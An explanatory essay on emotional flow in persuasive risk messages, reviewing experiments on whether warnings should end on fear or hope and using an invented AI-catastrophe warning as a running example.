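# Emotional flow: ordering fear and hope in messages about catastrophic risk, including AI

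## Fear, hope and emotional flow in a risk message

Emotional flow is the course of a person's emotions from the start of a message to its end. Researchers in health communication took up the term in 2015, and a small body of experiments has since tried to find out whether the order of emotions in a warning changes what people believe, say and later do. The question is easiest to see in a warning short enough to turn around. Here is an invented one about artificial intelligence:

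> Companies are building AI systems that may soon outdo people at most kinds of work, and nobody yet knows how to make sure these systems stay under human control. If control fails, billions of people could die. Governments can still keep powerful AI under human control. They can require independent safety tests before a company releases a system, and they act sooner when voters ask them to.

And here it is the other way round:

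> Governments can still keep powerful AI under human control. They can require independent safety tests before a company releases a system, and they act sooner when voters ask them to. Companies are building AI systems that may soon outdo people at most kinds of work, and nobody yet knows how to make sure such systems stay under human control. If control fails, billions of people could die.

Both readers see the same sentences, but one finishes with something to ask a politician for and the other finishes on the deaths. A writer could also keep to a single emotion by cutting either the hopeful part or the threat part.

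Most experiments on this choice use messages about health, and some use messages about climate. A person acting alone can avoid most of the dangers in these messages, for example by wearing sunscreen or leaving the phone in a bag. Nobody can avoid an AI catastrophe that way, so the findings apply only indirectly to the warning above.

### Fear, hope and efficacy

Much of this research rests on appraisal theory, which holds that emotions follow from people's judgements about how events affect their goals. Dillard and Nabi (2006), in *The Persuasive Influence of Emotion in Cancer Prevention and Detection Messages*, trace fear to perceived danger, meaning a high probability of serious harm. A reader can therefore agree that losing control of AI would be terrible and still feel no fear, because they think it unlikely or expect it to happen to somebody else.

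The psychologist Richard Lazarus distinguished fright from anxiety. As quoted in The Behavioral Scientist's *Lazarus Theory of Emotion*, fright is a response to "an immediate, concrete, and overwhelming physical danger", while anxiety comes from facing an "uncertain, existential threat". A film of a car crash probably produces something like fright, and a paragraph about future AI systems probably produces something closer to anxiety. Questionnaires often average "frightened", "scared" and "anxious" into one fear score, so a result about "fear" from a road-safety video may not describe the feeling that an AI warning arouses.

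Hope also depends on a judgement about probability. *Re-visiting hope as a discrete emotion and its role in Persuasion* (2023), which is typical of the communication research, defines hope as a positive emotion about a goal that a person has not yet reached and has an uncertain but nonzero chance of reaching. Philosophers have long used a similar definition. The "standard account" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines hope as a desire for an outcome and a belief that it is possible.

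By the communication researchers' definition, a writer can destroy hope in two ways. If the AI warning leaves readers thinking that catastrophe is certain, they have nothing to hope for. If the writer promises that engineers will solve the problem in any case, readers feel reassured rather than hopeful, and they see less danger without being asked to do anything.

Lazarus's phrase for hope begins "fearing the worst but yearning for better". People can't feel hope about a danger without some sense of the danger, so messages that put hope first are seldom free of threat at the start. The second version of the AI warning, for example, opens with governments keeping AI "under human control", and even a reader with no earlier context will suspect that control could fail.

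Efficacy, the belief that an action will work and that people can do it, usually turns a danger into an occasion for hope. In the textbook chapter *Hope Appeals*, Amber Worthington gives the example of a campaign in Utqiaġvik, in northern Alaska, that might ask residents to turn off their porch lights so that everyone can see the night sky. Worthington explains that a resident may feel able to turn off a porch light (high self-efficacy) but doubt that it would darken the sky (low response efficacy). Under the theory Worthington presents, a person who lacks either belief will not feel hope, though Worthington adds that the theory needs more testing.

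Shared problems call for a third belief, collective efficacy, which is the belief that we can do it together. The Climate Advocacy Lab's *Communicating Hope about Societal Issues*, a research summary for climate campaigners, lists it with the other two as an ingredient of a hopeful message. In the AI warning, self-efficacy may be high because writing to a politician is easy. It is much harder to believe that enough voters will write or that safety tests would catch a dangerous system, and a driver who wants to stop texting at the wheel has neither of these doubts.

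### Emotional flow and emotional shifts

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger in order to move people to a recommended action. Public health campaigns have used fear appeals for decades. The standard version presents a threat and then tells people what they can do about it, which is called the efficacy component. Nabi and Myrick (2018), in *Uplifting Fear Appeals*, argue that the threat is associated with fear and the efficacy component probably with hope. If they are right, the standard fear appeal has always been a fear-then-hope message, and researchers who measured only fear missed the hope.

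Nabi (2015), in *Emotional Flow in Persuasive Health Messages*, proposed studying that change directly. Research on persuasion had concentrated on single emotions, fear above all, and Nabi suggested following how a person's emotion evolves over the course of a message, or even across the messages of a whole campaign. In the same year Nabi and Green (2015), in *The Role of a Narrative's Emotional Flow in Promoting Persuasive Outcomes*, worked the idea out for stories. They describe emotional flow as a series of emotional shifts, each shift being one change of emotion along the way. (The term has nothing to do with "flow" in the sense of losing oneself in a task.)

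Alam (2018), in *Persuasive Effects of Emotional Flow in Narratives*, describes the kinds of emotional shift that Nabi and Green distinguish: from fear to hope or back again, from one unpleasant emotion to another, such as fear to anger, or from a weak form of an emotion to a strong one, such as unease to fright. Nearly all the experiments on order use a single shift between a negative and a positive emotion. A feature-length documentary may contain dozens of shifts of every kind, and a director cannot work out how to arrange them from a result about one reversal in a short text.

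One of Nabi and Green's suggestions, as summarised in OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2016), is that emotional shifts persuade people by taking up mental energy, which leaves them less able to argue with the message. That reasoning applies equally to a turn from hope to fear and a turn from fear to hope. The communication researcher Susana Peinado compared the two directions in *The Use of Emotional Shifts in Health Messages as a Strategy* (2016). She posed an open question instead of a hypothesis because the existing literature offered so little that any prediction would rest "more on guesswork than theory".

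### The four-message experiment

Peinado ran the first experiment to compare both orders of fear and hope with messages that used only one of those emotions. Of 409 students, 339 watched one of four short videos about texting while driving, and 70 watched nothing. The videos were made from a frightening clip, in which a young woman answers a text and crashes, and a hopeful clip, in which a young woman pulls over before she answers. Two videos showed one clip each, and the other two showed both clips in opposite orders. Peinado and Nabi later published the work as a journal article, *Emotional shifts in health messages as a strategy for generating talk* (2024). Alam used the same four-part design with 347 students and a written story about vodka mixed with energy drinks.

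The plan allows several comparisons that are easy to confuse. Suppose researchers tried it with the AI warning and asked people how strongly they intended to write to a politician, from 1 (no intention) to 7 (firm intention). The scores below are invented.

| Message | Ends on | Average intention (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat only | Threat | 4.6 |
| Hope only | Hope | 4.0 |
| Threat, then hope | Hope | 4.4 |
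| Hope, then threat | Threat | 4.4 |

The two mixed messages average 4.4 and the two single-emotion messages average 4.3, so the effect of having any emotional shift is 0.1.

To measure the ending effect, researchers compare the average for all messages that end on negative emotion with the average for all those that end on positive emotion. Messages that end on the threat average (4.6 + 4.4) / 2 = 4.5, and those that end on hope average (4.0 + 4.4) / 2 = 4.2. The ending effect is 0.3 in favour of the threat, and a hurried reader might conclude that a warning should put its threat last.

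But the order effect, the difference between two messages with the same parts in opposite order, is 4.4 − 4.4 = 0. Moving the threat to the end gained nothing. The 0.3 comes entirely from the single-emotion messages, which count as "ending" on the only emotion they contain. A little algebra makes this plain. With groups of equal size,

ending effect = ½ × (threat only − hope only) + ½ × (hope then threat − threat then hope)

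which here is ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0 = 0.3. Half of the ending effect measures whether threat beats hope when each stands alone, and that comparison has no order in it. The mixture can mislead in the other direction too. If "hope only" beat "threat only" by 0.4 while "hope then threat" beat "threat then hope" by 0.4, the ending effect would be zero and would hide a real order effect.

So only comparing the two mixed messages isolates the effect of order. Peinado's variable for the ending, "second emotional valence", pools the messages in this way. For attitudes to texting while driving, Peinado found an effect of the ending but no significant effect of order.

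However, failing to find an order effect is also weak evidence, because the direct comparison uses only half the participants. Peinado's attitude scores had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a seven-point scale, and 87 and 83 students saw the two mixed videos. By a rough calculation from those figures, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.28 points for the order effect and about 0.20 for the ending effect, so an order effect of 0.2 points could easily go unnoticed.

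Mixed and single-emotion messages can also differ in length. Alam's single-emotion stories were 206 and 232 words long and the mixed ones 429 and 419, and Alam concedes that readers may have responded to the longer story rather than the emotional shift. Peinado's videos have the same problem on a smaller scale, at 50 and 54 seconds for single emotions and 80 for mixed. Padding the short versions would not really solve this, because the added material would have content of its own. Reversing the order of two parts barely changes the length, which is another reason to compare the two orders directly.

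All of Peinado's videos ended with the same series of screens, which gave the increased risk of a crash, told viewers that it is easy to wait or pull over, and encouraged them to talk to friends and family. The "threat only" video therefore contained some efficacy information, and the video that went from hope to threat did not quite end on the threat. One screen is enough to tell a driver to pull over, but an AI warning would need more than that to make its remedy believable, so the amount of efficacy information in each version would matter more.

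### Did people feel what the researchers intended?

A writer trying to frighten people may fail. Dillard and Nabi cite earlier work in which about a third of the public service announcements designed as fear appeals did not arouse fear. They also describe an advertisement in which a former tobacco lobbyist, dying of cancer, apologises for lying. On a scale from 0 to 4, viewers reported more sadness (1.40) and slightly more anger (1.10) than fear (1.04). Researchers therefore run a manipulation check, a test of whether the message produced the feelings the experiment depends on.

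Alam asked readers how they had felt during the first and second parts of the story, from 1 (extremely negative) to 7 (extremely positive). Ratings changed by an average of 2.94 points between the two parts of the mixed stories, and by 1.45 points in the single-emotion stories, where they should have barely changed. Readers rated their feelings at the end of the story at 2.14 after a "negative" ending and 4.21 after a "positive" one, which is roughly neutral on this scale.

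The check also did not measure what kind of positive feeling people had. In the positive part of Alam's story, a student enjoys himself at a bar with the drink that later stops his heart. In the version that ends well, he recalls the fun from his hospital bed. That is a shift from negative to positive emotion by the definition above, but it offers no remedy and little to hope for. Results from this story can support claims about shifts between bad and good feelings, but they are much weaker evidence on whether to end an AI warning by describing safety tests.

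It also matters when emotion is measured. After the videos, Peinado asked students how much they had felt each of eleven emotions, and the two mixed videos did not differ significantly on any of them. This is expected, since both used the same clips, but ratings of a whole video cannot show which feeling came first. For the order, Peinado relied on a pretest in which viewers rated the two parts of each video separately. They reported about twice as large a change between the parts in the mixed videos (3.27 points) as in the single-emotion ones (1.68).

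### Transportation and indirect effects

Many of these studies also measure transportation, which is absorption in a story. Alam asked readers how far they agreed with ten statements, including "I could picture myself in the scene". The theory is that absorbed readers give their attention to the plot and have little left for arguing against the message. This theory fits a story about a student in hospital better than a policy essay with no characters.

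Researchers usually treat transportation as the middle link in a chain, where the shift absorbs people and that absorption changes their minds. Statisticians call an effect that runs through a third variable an indirect effect, and they estimate it by multiplying the links. With invented numbers, if a mixed message raises transportation by 0.4 points, and each extra point of transportation goes with 0.25 points more intention to act, the indirect effect is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 points.

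Suppose readers of the mixed message and readers of the single-emotion message end up with the same average intention. The calculation still yields 0.1. Perhaps the mixed message also tires or annoys its readers, which cancels the 0.1. Perhaps there is a true gain too small for the experiment to detect. Or perhaps absorption does not cause intention at all. Researchers randomly assign people to messages, but not to levels of absorption, and a student who already worries about drinking may both become absorbed in a story about it and resolve to drink less. In that case, the calculation counts a difference between people as an effect of the message.

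An indirect effect can be a good clue to how a message works if the message makes an overall difference, but otherwise it is weak evidence that the message works at all. According to Peinado's abstract, the mixed videos affected persuasion indirectly, through emotional intensity and deeper processing. Yet the videos made no significant overall difference to attitudes, self-efficacy or intentions straight after viewing.

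Such effects can be small even when every link in the chain is statistically significant. In one of Alam's chains, the standardised link is 0.16 from shift to transportation, 0.26 from transportation to the belief that the drinks are dangerous, −0.55 from that belief to a favourable attitude, and 0.55 from attitude to the intention to drink them. Multiplied together, these give an indirect effect of about −0.013.

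## The case for ending on hope

Researchers who want a warning to end on hope usually assume that readers would otherwise look away. On this view, the threat gets readers' attention, and the hopeful part then gives them a reason not to dismiss what they have just learned. Several theories support this view. Some imply that the hopeful part must come last, but others imply only that a message needs one somewhere, which could be in the first paragraph.

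### A way out of the danger

The best-known theory is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, a person who receives a warning first judges the threat by asking how bad it would be and whether it could happen to them. If the danger seems trivial or remote, they lose interest. If it seems serious, they become afraid and then judge their efficacy by asking whether the recommended action works and whether they can do it.

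People who answer yes deal with the danger, which Witte calls danger control. Hominski and Lin (2026) give the examples of looking for information and deciding to get a vaccine in *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*. People who answer no are still afraid, so they turn to fear control, which means managing the fear by avoiding the subject, playing the danger down or rejecting the message. Fear control explains why a more frightening warning can sometimes do worse than a milder one. Hominski and Lin describe a meningitis study by Gore and Campanella Bracken in which a low-threat message with strong efficacy information led people towards danger control, while a high-threat message without it led them towards fear control.

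The model clearly supports including a way out, but gives much weaker support for putting it last. Readers make the two judgements in a fixed order, but the text need not follow that order. Someone who has read that governments can require safety tests for AI can still remember this two sentences later, when they read about the deaths.

Witte's model could even be used to argue against a hopeful ending. If people become defensive as soon as they feel afraid and see no way out, a long section on the threat may lose them before the remedy arrives. That hardly matters in a two-paragraph warning, but it could matter a lot in a ninety-minute film that keeps its remedy for the last ten minutes. But people also have little reason to care about a remedy until they know what it is for. The model doesn't establish which effect is larger.

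Hominski and Lin report Lucy Popova's objections that nobody has found unequivocal support for all twelve of the model's propositions, and that traits such as anxiety may affect behaviour directly. Most tests of the model concern personal health. Scharks, who applies it to climate change in the dissertation *Threatening Messages in Climate Change Communication*, calls threatening messages on that subject "oft-discussed but little studied".

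### Arousal that outlasts the fear

Fear raises the heart rate and makes the palms sweat, and these changes take time to fade. According to the psychologist Dolf Zillmann's theory of excitation transfer, the leftover arousal intensifies a second emotion that begins before it fades. Hope should therefore feel stronger after fear than it would alone.

The same reasoning applies to a message that turns from hope to fear, where arousal left over from the hope should strengthen the fear. Zillmann's theory therefore supports ending on hope only if hope is the emotion worth strengthening. The case would be stronger if fear left more arousal behind than hope does, which seems likely but is a separate claim.

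One recent experiment counts somewhat against the theory. Lee, Martinez and Bolls (2026), in *Emotional Flow in Vaccine Communication*, showed 86 students four videos in which a young man read a script about COVID-19 vaccination and campus life. In two videos he spoke only of regaining concerts, games and time with friends. The other two combined hope with the prospect of losing these things. Sensors on the students' fingers recorded more arousal during the mixed videos, as Zillmann's theory would suggest. But the students reported less hope after them (4.30 against 5.12 on a seven-point scale) and more scepticism (2.82 against 2.15). They were also slightly less favourable to the university's vaccine requirement.

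This test is not decisive, because students rated each video as a whole and the wholly positive videos contained more hopeful material. The paper is also unclear about the order in the mixed videos. Its figure captions describe a shift from negative to positive, but its discussion has both kinds of video beginning in a similar tone, which would put the loss second. Still, if the captions are right, the mixed videos ended on hope and raised arousal, yet the same students felt less hopeful after them than after the gains-only videos.

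### Wanting to leave a bad mood

Zillmann also proposed mood management theory, which holds that people choose media to keep good moods and repair bad ones. Somebody who comes home miserable, for example, may put on a comedy. Nabi and Green, in *The Role of a Narrative's Emotional Flow in Promoting Persuasive Outcomes*, extend the idea to stories. They suggest that the wish for an emotional shift affects which messages people pick, and that the shifts then keep them engaged. They expect the effects to continue after the story ends, because people who respond emotionally to a story keep thinking about its topic and talk to others about it.

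On this account, a frightened viewer wants to feel better and can either leave or stay for the hopeful part. The account also applies to the decision to start watching. A person who expects two hours of dread may choose another film, in which case the order of the scenes can't affect them.

Fitzgerald, Green and Paravati (2020), in *Restorative Narratives*, make a related argument about news of suffering. They draw on research into the "collapse of compassion", in which people suppress their feelings and become less willing to help when they see many victims and expect caring about them to be a burden. If a story promises some recovery, people may not need to protect themselves in this way.

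People who only want to feel better have no particular reason to act. A hopeful ending may improve their mood so much that they become complacent, which is the main worry of those who would rather end on the threat.

Advertising research also offers direct evidence on order, and it is mixed. *The influence of experience and sequence of conflicting emotions on ad attitudes* reports two experiments comparing advertisements whose emotions improved with ones whose emotions declined. When people judged the advertisements without feeling the emotions themselves, they preferred emotions that improved. When they felt the emotions, they preferred the declining version, apparently because the good feeling at the start helped them cope with the bad feeling that followed. The preference reversed when a delay let the good feeling fade first. The experiments measured whether people liked an advertisement,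 not whether they would heed a warning, but they weaken the idea that everyone likes a message better when it ends well.

### Hope as a push towards a goal

Another argument starts from what each emotion makes people do. In many theories of emotion, sadness leads people to withdraw, while hope moves them towards a goal. Nabi's 2015 paper on emotional flow gives the example of a message that uses humour first to win attention, then sadness to make people think harder, and finally hope to motivate them to act. Nabi and Myrick's work on fear appeals adds that hope may matter most alongside self-efficacy.

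This is hard to test because the hopeful part of a message usually also contains the practical advice. If people act after reading it, they may have responded to the hope or to the advice. Siegenthaler, Ort and Fahr (2021), in *The influence of valence shifts in fear appeals on message processing*, found a good way to separate the two. They recruited 252 people at a Swiss university to watch a two-minute public service film about stress at work. The first part was always threatening, with a supervisor calling outside office hours and work that never ended. The second part always gave the same advice, such as sleeping enough, taking breaks and silencing the phone. Some viewers saw this advice with joyous music and bright colours, and others saw it with frightening music and dark images.

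While watching, viewers moved a slider between 0 (unpleasant) and 100 (pleasant). From the first part to the second, their ratings rose by an average of 14.5 points with the bright ending and 2.4 points with the dark ending. Ratings may have risen even with the dark ending because useful advice is a little cheering, despite frightening music.

The films changed how people felt, but the version people saw had almost no correlation with their belief in the advice (−0.02) or their intention to follow it (0.05). The researchers found a benefit only among viewers who already reported a lot of stress, and only as an indirect effect. In that group, the bright ending was associated with a more positive emotional shift, the shift with greater efficacy, and greater efficacy with stronger intentions. This indirect effect was 0.09 points on a five-point scale. Siegenthaler and colleagues conclude that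 positive shifts improve such messages, especially for the people most affected, but their numbers suggest that the shifts may help only those people, and only slightly.

Lee and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a study by Lu and Yuan (2023) of a film promoting measles vaccination. A shift from fear to hope raised people's intentions to campaign for the cause, but only among those who found the issue highly relevant. This is a concern for AI warnings, which often have to reach people who have never thought of the danger as relevant to them.

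Siegenthaler and colleagues began every film with the threat, so they did not test the effect of order. Viewers who saw the dark ending got the same remedy at the same point as the other viewers, and most were about as ready to follow it. If that holds for other subjects, a writer who ends on a clear remedy may lose little by leaving out the uplifting music.

### Relief after fear

The oldest argument for ending on hope relies on relief from fear rather than on hope itself. In the 1950s, Carl Hovland and colleagues treated fear as a drive similar to hunger. Fear is unpleasant, so people learn to repeat whatever reduces it. If a person's fear falls while they are thinking about the recommended action, the relief rewards them for accepting the advice. Persuasion should therefore depend on fear rising and then falling.

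This account makes the clearest prediction about order. Fear falls at the end of a message that presents the threat before the remedy, but is at its height at the end if the remedy comes first. The two versions should therefore have different effects even though they contain the same sentences.

John Rossiter and Jennifer Thornton (2004) tested the idea with television advertisements against speeding. As Siegenthaler and colleagues summarise the result, relief at the end of a fear appeal made people more likely to perform the recommended behaviour. That is better evidence than a stated intention. But the comparison was between frightening messages with and without relief, and it did not put the relief first. (It is hard to see how anyone could, since relief needs something to be relieved from.)

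James Dillard and colleagues (2017) studied fear during a message about screening for bowel cancer. Earlier researchers had mostly compared different people and found that persuasion increased linearly with fear. Dillard and colleagues also tracked each person's fear through the message and found that persuasion was associated with fear that rose and then fell. This fits the relief account well. However, researchers can't randomly assign people to calm down, so those whose fear fell may have been people who already found the screening easy to accept.

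In experiments in Poland, the psychologists Dariusz Dolinski and Richard Nawrat (1998) frightened people, relieved them, and then had someone ask them for an unrelated favour, such as filling in a questionnaire. In one experiment, pedestrians who had just crossed a road illegally heard a police whistle, then looked round and saw no police officer. In another, drivers found a slip of paper on their windscreen that looked like a parking ticket but turned out to be harmless. These people agreed to the request more often than people who had not been frightened.

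Dolinski and Nawrat suggest that people whose fear has suddenly vanished act for a moment without much thought. If so, we can learn little from the experiments about the kind of persuasion a warning needs. The request had nothing to do with the danger, and it came moments after the fear ended. The technique might help someone collect signatures outside a cinema, but it would be a poor basis for a change of mind that has to last for years, and using it on purpose is somewhat distasteful.

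The relief was also complete, because the danger had never existed. A driver who slows down can feel nearly the same relief, since most of the danger from their own speeding ends at once. But someone who reads the AI warning and writes to a politician is in almost as much danger afterwards as before. To give that reader the kind of relief that Dolinski and Nawrat produced, the warning would have to include false reassurance.

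### Stories of recovery

Supporters of hopeful endings often cite restorative narratives, stories that move from hardship to recovery or strength. The idea comes from journalism. Tenore (2024), in *Restorative Narratives*, complains that reporters cover the deaths and damage after a disaster, then move on without telling how survivors cope and what they learn. Unlike reporting about solutions, a restorative narrative can show a person's resilience without offering a remedy for the disaster.

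The first experiment in *Restorative Narratives for Health Promotion* (Fitzgerald, Paravati and colleagues, 2020) compared a restorative story about a woman's illness with a negative one. Readers of the restorative story felt better and were more willing to share it. The researchers concluded that such stories may foster more helping, though their evidence on willingness to help was an indirect effect through readers' emotions. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made no difference. The experiment compared a hopeful story with a bleak one and did not test the same parts in reverse order.

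Fitzgerald, Green and Paravati ran two further experiments. In the first, 315 students and online workers watched one of three news films, each three and a half minutes long, about Ruben, who had saved several people during a tornado in Joplin, Missouri. In the restorative version Ruben gets his dream job, in the negative version anxiety costs him that job, and the third version leaves out his later life. Willingness to volunteer for disaster relief averaged 3.43 out of 5 after the restorative film, 3.11 after the negative one and 3.05 after the third. Only the difference between the restorative film and the third was statistically significant. Willingness to donate and the wish to share the story did not differ significantly between the films.

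The second experiment bears more directly on endings. The researchers gave 409 people a story of roughly 930 words about Brian, who loses his son, becomes addicted to drugs and ends up homeless. They then asked readers to imagine dividing $20 among several charities.

| Version | Middle of the story | Ending | Average gift to a homelessness charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restorative | Brian recovers | He prepares for a new life | $5.59 |
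| Restorative with a negative ending | Brian recovers | He returns to drugs | $4.03 |
| Negative | Brian seeks help but cannot recover | He returns to drugs | $4.96 |

Readers gave significantly more when Brian's recovery lasted than when he relapsed. They also felt better and were more eager to share the story and read others like it. Fitzgerald and colleagues conclude that a restorative narrative may need a positive ending to keep its effects. The evidence for this is quite good for feelings and sharing.

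The evidence that people are more willing to help after a restorative story than after a negative one is weaker than the researchers' summary suggests. The gap between the two groups, $5.59 against $4.96, was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published spread puts the margin of error on that 63-cent gap at about a dollar. When the researchers asked directly about donating and volunteering, on scales from 0 to 100, the three groups were within about 1.5 points of each other. McAllister later failed to replicate the restorative result.

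The lowest gifts came after the story that raised hope and then took it away. A disappointing ending may be worse than steady gloom, although this difference was not significant either. Readers could also have reasonably concluded that the rescue mission doesn't work very well, since Brian went back to drugs after it helped him. In that case, the ending changed response efficacy as well as emotion.

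This problem affects any life story, because reversing the order of events changes what happened. A man who recovers and then relapses has had a different life from one who relapses and then recovers. The AI warning is different, because a writer can put the safety tests before or after the deaths without changing any claim. Later work on restorative stories has the same limit as the life stories. In *Narratives to Increase Prosociality Toward Refugees*, Paravati, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2022) gave 597 people stories about refugees with and without restorative elements, so the stories again differed in content.

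These are also stories about helping somebody else. Readers of Brian's story were in no danger themselves, and the restorative version made them less afraid. Reducing fear is not a problem when the aim is a donation, but a warning may need some of it.

### Climate policy and advocacy

The study closest to the subject of AI catastrophe concerns a danger that nobody can avoid alone. Nabi, Gustafson and Jensen (2018), in *Framing Climate Change*, tested messages about environmental policy and measured attitudes to the policies and willingness to campaign for them. They combined two choices. A message either included a threat part or left it out, and it described the policy either through what people would gain by adopting it or through what they would lose by not adopting it. This gives four messages:

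- threat, then the gains from acting
- threat, then the losses from not acting
- the gains alone
- the losses alone

Nabi, Gustafson and Jensen report that emotion, especially hope, linked the gain-framed messages to support for the policies and to advocacy. They also conclude that the results support sequencing emotions. This is encouraging for anyone writing about AI, because hope played a part in a political outcome as well as in personal habits such as using sunscreen.

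But the design can't show that hope should come last, because none of the four messages puts the policy before the threat. It can show whether describing gains works better after a threat than alone, and whether gains work better than losses after the same threat. The link through hope is also only an indirect effect, and part of it may come from people who already believed in climate policy.

### A melanoma film with and without its hopeful end

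Noland (2025), in *Go with the flow*, tested Nabi's suggestion of humour, then sadness, then hope. The material came from *Dear 16-Year-Old Me*, a public service film in which people who have had experience of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, talk to their younger selves. It begins with jokes (one speaker warns against the new Star Wars films), turns to symptoms and to the people melanoma has killed, and closes with prevention and treatment. Noland cut it into three versions and randomly assigned 52 students, 44 of them women, to watch one:

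| Version | Length | Arousal (out of 9) | Pleasure (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour, sadness | 1:48 | 4.06 | 3.28 |
| Humour, sadness, neutral facts | 3:28 | 3.88 | 3.94 |
| Humour, sadness, hope | 3:20 | 5.41 | 4.53 |

Students who saw the hopeful ending were significantly more aroused than either other group. They also reported significantly more pleasure than those whose film stopped at the sadness, though not more than those who got the neutral facts. Their average pleasure rating was still slightly on the unpleasant side of the scale's midpoint.

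Noland takes the higher arousal as support for excitation transfer, in which arousal left over from one emotion adds to the next. The version with neutral facts is a sensible control for length, and it shows that a longer film alone does not explain the result. But no group watched the hopeful clip by itself. That clip may simply be more exciting than a list of the causes of melanoma, in which case no arousal had to carry over from the sadness.

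The effects on persuasion give less support to a hopeful ending. Noland compared the hopeful version with the one that stopped at sadness and estimated indirect effects through arousal. The hopeful version's extra arousal was associated with a lower willingness to like, share or comment on the film (−0.34 points on a seven-point scale) and with lower perceived risk of melanoma (−0.29). Noland suggests that arousal distracted students from the message. Noland found no significant indirect effect on attitudes to the film or on plans to look for more information.

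These negative paths deserve the same caution as positive ones. Both confidence intervals only just exclude zero, and the direct paths were positive, at 0.28 and 0.25. Adding the paths gives overall differences of about −0.06 for engagement and −0.04 for perceived risk, both close to zero. So the hopeful ending appears to have changed how students felt without much changing what they thought or meant to do. With about 17 people in each group, Noland could expect to detect only large effects and might easily have missed a useful moderate one.

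Noland didn't reverse the order either. Every version began with humour and sadness, so the experiment compares having a hopeful ending with not having one. The hopeful clip also contained the information about prevention and treatment. A viewer who learns that melanoma is preventable could reasonably feel less at risk without being distracted.

Hominski and Lin used a similar design with many more people. They gave 440 American students one of three messages about HPV, a virus that can cause cancer: facts alone, facts followed by a threat, or facts followed by a threat and then hope. Among the unvaccinated students, the intention to get the vaccine did not differ significantly between the three messages. Emotions did not differ significantly across the whole sample either, so the hopeful ending may not have made students noticeably more hopeful. Their existing opinions of vaccines were the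 strongest predictor of what they intended to do.

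## The case for ending on the threat

People who favor ending a warning on the threat think that readers who are left uneasy have a reason to act. They worry that a comforting last paragraph removes that reason, because readers feel better, assume the danger is in hand and go back to what they were doing. Greta Thunberg took this view in 2019, when she told the audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos that she wanted them to panic rather than be hopeful.

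Climate researchers disagree about this too, according to *Can you picture it* (Troy, 2025). Some warn that frightening messages leave people feeling helpless, while others think people need to stay aware of the threat or they will get a false sense of security.

### How a comforting end could do harm

Advocates of ending on hope use Hovland's idea that relief from fear rewards people for accepting advice. The idea can also support ending on the threat, because relief rewards whatever people were doing when it came. If a film ends with uplifting music and a confident engineer, viewers may get their relief just from watching to the end. Someone who leaves the cinema still afraid has to find relief elsewhere, perhaps by doing what the film recommended.

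People may also find relief from the discomfort by thinking about something else. Discomfort gives them a reason to act only if they know of an action and believe it will help, so a message that ends on the threat still needs to present a remedy earlier. In the second version of the AI warning, readers learn about safety tests first and the deaths last, and the writer hopes the deaths will turn their attention back to the tests.

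That bet is safer in messages about texting while driving, because putting the phone in a bag removes most of the danger and the unease. Writing to a politician about AI removes neither, so ignoring the subject may be the easiest way to feel better.

A late threat might also make people think harder. Peinado cites the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson and the communication researcher Annie Lang, who both suggest that people process negative material more carefully than positive material. Overlooking a danger usually does more harm than overlooking something pleasant. If they are right, readers will pay the closest attention to the end of a message when the threat comes there.

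The argument that a threat feels stronger by contrast with earlier hope is less convincing. Peinado describes a 1983 experiment in which people watched comedy clips and then horror clips, or the reverse, and rated whichever came later as more intense. Like excitation transfer, this effect would strengthen late hope as well as a late threat. Peinado's own videos produced no such boost, as negative emotion averaged 2.95 out of 7 after the threat alone and 2.75 after hope followed by the threat.

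### Good news about carbon emissions

The best-known evidence for complacency comes from climate change, a danger that nobody can avoid alone. In 2014, for the first time in 40 years, global carbon emissions did not grow. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, asked whether news of this kind would encourage people to help cut emissions further. (The same news could sound bleak. Desdemona Despair (2016), a blog that reprinted the paper's abstract, added that humans had still emitted a record 9.8 gigatonnes of carbon that year.)

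In the first study, of 574 people, negative emotions were strongly related to the motivation to reduce climate change and to feelings of efficacy, while hope was much more weakly related to both. This doesn't show that distress causes motivation, since people who already care about the climate are likely to report plenty of both.

The main experiment is better evidence. Hornsey and Fielding gave 431 people an optimistic, a pessimistic or a neutral message about progress in reducing global emissions. Readers of the optimistic message saw climate change as less of a risk to themselves, and felt less distressed about it, than readers of the pessimistic one. They were also less motivated to help.

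Hornsey and Fielding tested whether good news makes up for this by convincing people that action works. The optimistic message did not increase efficacy, and the pessimistic message did not reduce it. The second finding is a problem for the view that a bleak message without a hopeful ending will leave people feeling powerless.

The explanation is that lower perceived risk reduces distress, which in turn reduces motivation. The usual doubts about indirect effects apply to the later steps. But it is fairly clear that a cheerful message about a collective danger can make people less worried without making them feel more capable.

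The experiment doesn't show where in a message the good news should go, because nobody read a message that moved from bad news to good or from good to bad. A writer who learned that pessimism beats optimism still wouldn't know whether to open with a hopeful paragraph, end with one or leave it out.

### Four videos about texting while driving

Peinado's experiment did vary the order and provides the main evidence for putting the threat last. In the dissertation, Peinado was mainly studying whether emotional shifts get people talking about a message, and was not looking for this result.

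The 409 students were a suitable audience because their average age was under 20 and about three quarters of them texted while driving at least occasionally. They first answered questions about their habits and personality. Then they watched one of the four videos, or nothing, and rated their attitudes, their confidence and their intentions. A week later Peinado sent them another questionnaire, about their conversations and driving, and 403 completed it. In their article, Peinado and Nabi report on 333 of the viewers.

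These are each group's average ratings, all on a scale from 1 to 7. A lower attitude score means more opposition to texting while driving.

| Video | Attitude | Self-efficacy | Depth of processing | Intention to talk | Intention to avoid texting | Talked within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat only | 2.00 | 5.69 | 4.75 | 3.82 | 5.42 | 42% |
| Hope, then threat | 2.16 | 5.57 | 5.07 | 4.20 | 5.43 | 41% |
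| Hope only | 2.20 | 5.49 | 4.49 | 3.76 | 5.43 | 26% |
| Threat, then hope | 2.32 | 5.37 | 4.76 | 3.50 | 5.33 | 27% |
| No video | 2.19 | 5.46 | – | 3.68 | 5.21 | 30% |

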